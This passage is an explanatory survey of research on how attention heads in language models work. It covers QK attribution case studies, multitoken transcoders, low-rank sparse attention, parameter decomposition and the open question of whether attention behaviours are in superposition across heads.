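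On ordinary text, none of the top examples for the answer-selection head was a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising since such questions are rare. The examples came from many kinds of text, and the plots of queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud, not separate clusters. In each case that Luger and colleagues traced, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature showed that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit copied what was stored there. These cases included answering multiple-choice questions, labelling the sentiment of a text, and following a dialogue between two speakers.

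Different features take part each time, so the head could be doing one general thing or many separate ones. To look into this, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and searched for features that end up pointing the same way. Two features can be unrelated in the residual stream and identical to a head:

$$(1, 0, 0)\, W_K = (0, 1, 0)\, W_K = (1, 0) \quad \text{for} \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

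The nearest features to "correct answer" were other markers of relevant content. Many of these had nothing to do with multiple choice and were almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The nearest features for the previous head's year behaviour were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, broad function, but they are not fully convinced. They had examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" was too vague for another example to disprove, because it could describe almost anything that a model attends to.

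If the guess is right, it weakens the objection based on the Llama models. A head that attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant could use "correct answer" features when the question comes first and some other marker when it comes last. Nobody has tested this on the same model.

**One middle-layer head attends to the odd one out.** The words it links are mostly places, with some people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is better known as a Net. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", who, unlike Messi, played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city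 than to any of the others.

The head's weights explain this. After subtracting the averages, the researchers compared each country's query with the keys of different cities. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign. The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than raising the foreign city's score, and softmax then gives the foreign city more weight. If four local cities each scored −2 and one foreign city scored 0, with no other words, the foreign city would get a weight of 0.65 and each local city about 0.09.

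The Ivory Coast passage, in which key composition put Zambia-related features at an "a", is an example from this head. The attention weight of 0.87 fell to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. The other 51 African countries usually gave higher weights than these, as the account predicts, but their median was only 0.27. Naming a different country therefore explains why the attention is not suppressed, but not why it is so strong for "Ivory Coast". Many of the head's other examples do not clearly fit the pattern, and some have nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues regard their findings as describing one part of what the head does.

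### What a score leaves unexplained

A QK attribution explains a score, but a head moves information according to its attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose a head gives tokens of type A a score of 8, tokens of type B a score of 4, and all other tokens a score of 0. In a text with one A, one B and one other token, A gets a weight of 0.98 and B gets 0.02. If the A is removed, B gets 0.98. The head follows the rule "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B", but B's score and its split into features are the same in both texts.

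Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, including those that received little attention, but they have no automatic way to identify which positions mattered. Luger and colleagues also looked at one pair of positions at a time and don't know how often heads use such priorities. Choosing the right positions matters in practice. For the odd-one-out head, an attribution for the foreign city alone would show little that raises its score, because the important terms are the negative ones at the other cities.

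The dictionary also leaves gaps. The terms with $\varepsilon$ in the expansion belong to no feature, so they complete the sum without explaining anything. Part of the multiple-choice computation was in these terms, and they also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not describe. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses no dictionary. It finds small subspaces in which queries and keys align by using contrasts between them, without any training. Some of these subspaces represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items belong together. Because the method relies on contrasts, a researcher seems to need some idea of what to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal features nobody had in mind, such as "numbers in steps of 5".

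It also takes many heads and positions to account for a typical edge, which is one reason these case studies are so laborious. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number by training GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse. To reach 90% of the total attribution, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original. That makes tracing easier, but it explains the retrained model, and the extra training may have changed some of the original's mechanisms.

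Outside researchers can't repeat most of the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are not public and the online demonstration of HeadVis covers only some of its heads. They can do similar work on open models: in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a version of HeadVis for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads. However, Anthropic's open-source release lacks two functions that the odd-one-out study relied on: entering one's own sentences and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen words.

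## Attention behaviours spread over several heads

The survey of GPT-2 Small estimated that about 90% of its heads do more than one thing, and the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does at least three. Earlier work raised doubts about whether single neurons are the right thing to describe, and these findings raise the same doubts about single heads. Several heads may also perform one behaviour together, but this is harder to demonstrate, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has done so in a real language model.

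### Several jobs in one head

A head can do several jobs without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that it can write unrelated things in different directions, whereas a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to separate its meanings. For instance, a head could write $(3, 0)$ when it links the two tokens of a year and $(0, 3)$ when it links two line breaks. A later component that reads only the second direction would respond to the line breaks but not the years.

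This argument covers only what a head writes. The head's behaviours still share one attention pattern, whose weights sum to one at each position, so two behaviours that apply at the same position could interfere with each other. This should be rare in the line-width head, because its three behaviours start from different kinds of token.

As an example of superposition across heads, suppose that heads A and B each write 1 along some direction when behaviour T occurs. When an unrelated behaviour O occurs, A writes 1 and B writes −1 along that direction. The sum is 2 for T and 0 for O, so a later component can use it to detect T. But head A writes the same value in both cases, and someone who studied the heads one at a time would probably misdescribe both heads.

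*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes small artificial models whose heads divide the important source tokens among themselves and produce the right answer only through their combined output. Attention layers can therefore learn to spread a behaviour over several heads, but this doesn't show that language models do so. According to *Evidence for Feature-Specific Error Correction in LLMs*, the evidence for superposition in language models is indirect even outside attention, and consists mainly of the success of SAEs.

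### Letting a feature use several heads

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for spread features in an 18-layer language model. They described the work as preliminary. Their main tool was the multitoken transcoder, a network of sparse features trained to predict what an attention sublayer writes. An encoder finds the features that are active at each position, as in an SAE. Each feature then travels to later positions through its own mixture of the model's existing attention patterns, and a decoder turns the result into an output vector:

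$$\hat y_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_{k,h}\, a_{ij}^h \Big) f_k(x_j).$$

Here $f_k(x_j)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at the source position, $d_k$ is the direction the feature writes, and the loading $\ell_{k,h}$ is how much it uses head $h$. Loadings can be negative, which allows a feature to have a pattern of weights that no single head can have. If head A gives two earlier tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.5 each, a feature with loadings of 1 on A and −1 on B has weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Many of the learned features combined a positive weight on the current token with a negative one on the previous token. Jermyn and colleagues were not sure what this is for, but suggested it might detect changes from one token to the next.

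Many of the transcoder's 100,000 features were interpretable. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the model's known induction heads.

The researchers tested whether features need several heads by training a version in which each feature could use only one. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often.

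Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, but a layer with several similar heads could give the same result. If three induction heads all help to copy a word, one feature with free loadings can represent this, while the restricted version needs three. The experiment shows that several heads often move the same information, but not whether each head's contribution would make sense on its own.

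The same caution applies to their evidence for features spread across layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They chose those layers because the clearest induction heads were there, so some of the reduction may come from two layers doing similar work.

### Replacing the layer with thousands of narrow heads

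A multitoken transcoder takes the original attention patterns as given. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained Lorsa layers to reproduce the output of each attention sublayer from its input. Each Lorsa head reads one direction, $w_v^h$, and writes one direction, $w_o^h$, so a single number describes its activation at a position:

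$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h \,\big(x_j \cdot w_v^h\big), \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h.$$

Only the $K$ Lorsa heads with the largest activations contribute at each position. Queries and keys have the same dimension as in the original heads, and groups of Lorsa heads share query and key weights to save parameters.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
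| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, with six wins, three losses and 15 ties in 24 comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, some Lorsa heads respond to numbers in sums. For "36+62=", three of these heads attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

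To trace the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M to the model's original heads, He and colleagues expressed the original heads' outputs in terms of the Lorsa heads' outputs. For about half of the Lorsa heads, a single original head supplied at least 90% of the contribution. About a quarter needed two original heads to reach that level, and the rest needed three or more. One Lorsa head that performs induction only for the word "you" received almost equal contributions from original heads 5.0 and 5.7. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads as about 25%, which may count only those that needed at least three.

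These units come from a training method, so a unit can be spread over several heads even if the model's behaviour is not. Both 5.0 and 5.7 are induction heads, and either could presumably promote "you" on its own.

A control experiment in the same paper also suggests that spreading matters less than the transcoder results imply. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's queries and keys to copies of the original ones, every Lorsa head had to attend exactly like one original head. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. He and colleagues emphasise that the learned patterns contain something the original ones lack, but the increase is small. The comparison with the single-head transcoders is rough, because a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of active features.

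### Features that need many dimensions

Both methods let each feature write in only one direction. A behaviour that copies many different words needs many directions, so these methods have to split it across several features. Lorsa, for example, produced separate induction heads for "ve", surnames, abbreviations and Italian text. Luger and colleagues think such cases may be better understood as single high-rank behaviours, which use many independent directions.

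The attention scores can need many dimensions too. Suppose a head should give a score of 5 when the current token matches an earlier one and 0 otherwise. With one-dimensional queries and keys, each score is a product of two numbers, such as $q_a k_b$ for the query of token "a" and the key of token "b". The head needs $q_a k_a = 5$ and $q_a k_b = 0$. Since $q_a$ cannot be zero, $k_b$ must be zero. But then $q_b k_b$ is also zero, and the head cannot match "b" with "b". Matching every token exactly takes one dimension per token in the vocabulary. Real heads have far fewer dimensions, so they can only approximate this rule.

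The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Lorsa performed much worse when its queries and keys had fewer than the original 64 dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features, but could not approximate them well with a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they allowed. Some of these were specific, such as one for induction on syllables that start with "C" or "K".

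There may be no natural number of dimensions for an attention feature. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features with similar loadings, group sizes varied smoothly, although they had expected many small groups for simple word associations and a few large ones for copying. Luger and colleagues suggest that most attention features might need between two and six dimensions, a number researchers have managed to interpret before, but that some might need nearly all the dimensions of a head. They propose the answer-selection head as a possible example of these larger features. If so, even a perfect method for separating behaviours would leave some that are hard to describe.

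### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's own weights into parts instead of training a substitute for the layer. The interpretability company Goodfire published their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in April. Their model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions, and they trained it on ordinary text from the Pile.

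Each part, which they call a subcomponent, is a matrix of rank one. It reads one direction $r_c$ from its input and writes one vector $w_c$. A weight matrix is the sum of its subcomponents plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c r_c^{\top} w_c + \text{remainder}, \qquad xW = \sum_c (x \cdot r_c)\, w_c + x \cdot \text{remainder}.$$

There are many ways to split a matrix like this, and most would reveal nothing about how the model works. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for a split in which each prediction needs only a few subcomponents. A second network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every position, from 0 for one that the model could do without to 1 for one that it needs. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor $m_c$ that can take any value in

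$$g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. Other penalties keep the importance values low and discourage subcomponents that matter on too many inputs.

Some of the factors are random, and others are adversarial, meaning an optimiser searches for the allowed combination that does the most damage. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a simpler test could classify both as unimportant. The optimiser would remove only one and shift the logit by 5, so the method has to treat both as important.

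The same requirement rules out a decomposition that memorises its training text. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every passage and mark only that component as important there. It would reproduce the predictions perfectly without describing the model. It fails because the test can also switch on components marked as unimportant, and the components for different passages would then interfere with one another.

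The decomposition of the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. Layer 1, the second of the four layers, had 15 for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values and 97 for attention outputs. Each of the query and key subcomponents had weight in more than one head.

That alone is weak evidence of shared computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The method splits the query matrix of all six heads at once, so a subcomponent can extend across heads from the start. The penalty on importance may also encourage sharing, since one subcomponent that serves six heads is penalised less than six that each serve one.

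### One pair of subcomponents in several heads

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score. If $w_c^h$ is the part of a subcomponent's output that belongs to head $h$, and the remainders are left aside, the score is a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $m$:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,m} (x_i \cdot r_c)\; \big(w_c^h\, R_{i-j}\, w_m^{h\top}\big)\; (x_j \cdot r_m).$$

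The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that rotary encodings apply for the distance between the two positions. The outer factors measure how active the two subcomponents are and are the same for every head. The middle factor differs between heads, so one pair of subcomponents can influence all six heads in different ways and at different distances.

The rank-one pairs add up before softmax, so together they can build a score of any rank. Separate rank-one heads could not do this, because each would apply its own softmax.

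The invented numbers below show how one pair of query and key subcomponents can produce similar behaviour in two heads. The example assumes that the query subcomponent's activation is 2 and the key subcomponent's is 3 at every position, and it omits the scaling. If nothing else affects the scores and each head can attend only to three earlier positions, the attention weights are as follows.

| | One token back | Two back | Three back |
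|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, middle factor | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Head A, score | 6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Head A, weight | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Head B, middle factor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Head B, score | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Head B, weight | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Without the pair, every score is 0 and both heads spread their attention evenly.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of query and key subcomponents behind previous-token behaviour, the first step of induction. Head 1 is the clearest previous-token head in layer 1, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend there. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In most of the layer's heads, their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

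When the researchers removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query subcomponents made hardly any difference. But subcomponent 316 also works with other keys, so this ablation does not isolate the pair's effect. To isolate it, the researchers subtracted only the pair's term from the attention scores on individual prompts. This also destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

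This is good evidence that the heads share a cause, but weaker evidence that they carry out one computation together. Two subcomponents that are almost always active behave much like a constant, and each head uses its own weights to turn that constant into a preference for nearby tokens. One could equally say that several heads do similar things with the same input.

The same query subcomponent also helps the heads attend to punctuation and line breaks, together with key subcomponent 119, which matters on 16% of tokens. The heads differ more in this case. Head 4 can attend to punctuation and line breaks many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. This difference in distance would be hard to see from any one head, although each head's pattern still seems easy to describe.

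A more selective behaviour is much less spread out, occurring mostly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. Query subcomponent 308 is active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because in the formula even a strong query contributes nothing without an active matching key. One matching key subcomponent responds to "it" and another mainly to "there". They distinguish "it is likely" from "she is late", though the heads sometimes attend to an "it" from an unrelated earlier sentence.

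### What each head carries

Several heads that attend to the previous token might all move the same information from it, or each might move a different part. One head reads at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together could carry more of the previous token's vector than one head could.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that each head's OV circuit reads and writes, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. For most pairs of heads, the directions they read overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, while the directions they wrote overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. The researchers cautiously concluded that the heads carry mostly different information.

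We would also expect an overlap close to random if the heads did not coordinate at all. The comparison makes it unlikely that the heads are simple copies of one another, but it does not show what each one carries or whether later layers use their outputs together. Testing for joint use would require intervening on the outputs, and the causal tests here concerned only where the heads attend.

In another example, the model is given "The princess lost" and predicts "her" with probability 0.586. In layer 3, an attention subcomponent carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and removing it changes the top prediction to "his". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so this too seems to be general previous-token attention. But the analysis traces subcomponents, not heads, and does not establish how the heads divide the work.

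### How far to trust the decomposition

The "princess" example also shows how misleading a small circuit can be. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce "her" and found that six were enough to raise its probability to 0.895. When they adversarially ablated the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial ablation kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under such ablation was then 0.443. The model normally relies on many more than six subcomponents, including some that suppress other answers. Circuits that researchers have tested only by removing everything else at once may have the same weakness.

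VPD does not withstand strong attacks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

Ordinary accuracy also falls. With only the subcomponents of non-zero importance, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The previous-token result depends less on how well this reduced model performs, because the researchers tested it by removing one subcomponent from the model or one term from the scores.

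A bigger doubt is whether the method works in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the model's activations. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

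| Matrix | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP input, layer 0 | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 22% | 57% |

VPD was therefore at or near chance in both larger models. Ignoring components of low importance, which had greatly improved VPD's score in Goodfire's own tests, did not change this. The developers of a rival method made the comparison, and it covers only one matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly all of their model at once. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the four-layer model's results will carry over to larger models.

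Cao and colleagues also decomposed all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices. In head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads from the name task, deleting one pair of query and key components from the weights greatly reduced the head's attention to the repeated name. This supports the idea of splitting scores into pairs. But they described the pair's role only within that head, so the result is not evidence for or against behaviours extending across heads.

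### Is this superposition?

In May 2026, a month after Goodfire's paper, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention features are spread over several heads but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Some of them had worked on *Progress on Attention*, which reported significant evidence of attention superposition. The two statements are compatible because *Progress on Attention* compared how well different dictionaries fit and did not produce any specific behaviour to inspect.

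Goodfire's examples are specific enough to inspect, but they probably don't meet the standard of Luger and colleagues, who want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when one looks at several heads together. Luger and colleagues therefore exclude a known group of line-breaking heads, because each makes sense alone. Previous-token behaviour would not count either, since it is easy to recognise in head 1. Goodfire's examples also come from a four-layer model, which is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

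Bushnaq and colleagues do not call their result superposition either. They reserve the word for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they say this may not happen in general. They describe three behaviours in a layer with six heads. The layer has 720 possible pairs of query and key subcomponents, but that doesn't show how many computations it performs, since one behaviour may involve many pairs and most pairs may do very little.

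The disagreement is partly about words. It seems that Goodfire found a mechanism shared by several heads, and that nobody has yet shown a behaviour in a real language model that exists only in the combination of heads.

A test could start with a pair of subcomponents that affects several heads and a later component that uses their output. Researchers would first remove the pair's contribution from one head at a time and then from all of them together, leaving every other contribution to the scores in place. Next they would keep it in one head only and amplify that head's output to make up for the others. There are three possible outcomes:

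- If the heads are copies, the later component should work almost normally.
- If they divide the work, it should lack some of the information it needs, but nothing unrelated should activate it.
- If the behaviour is in superposition, the amplified head should also activate it in unrelated cases.

In the earlier example, doubling head A's output gives the right value of 2 for behaviour T, but also gives 2 for behaviour O, which head B normally cancels. Only the last outcome would provide the example Luger and colleagues are looking for. To meet Goodfire's narrower definition, researchers would also have to find more such behaviours than there are heads involved. Goodfire has released its code, so others could try the test on a small model now, but to get a convincing result in a large model, they would first need a decomposition that works there.
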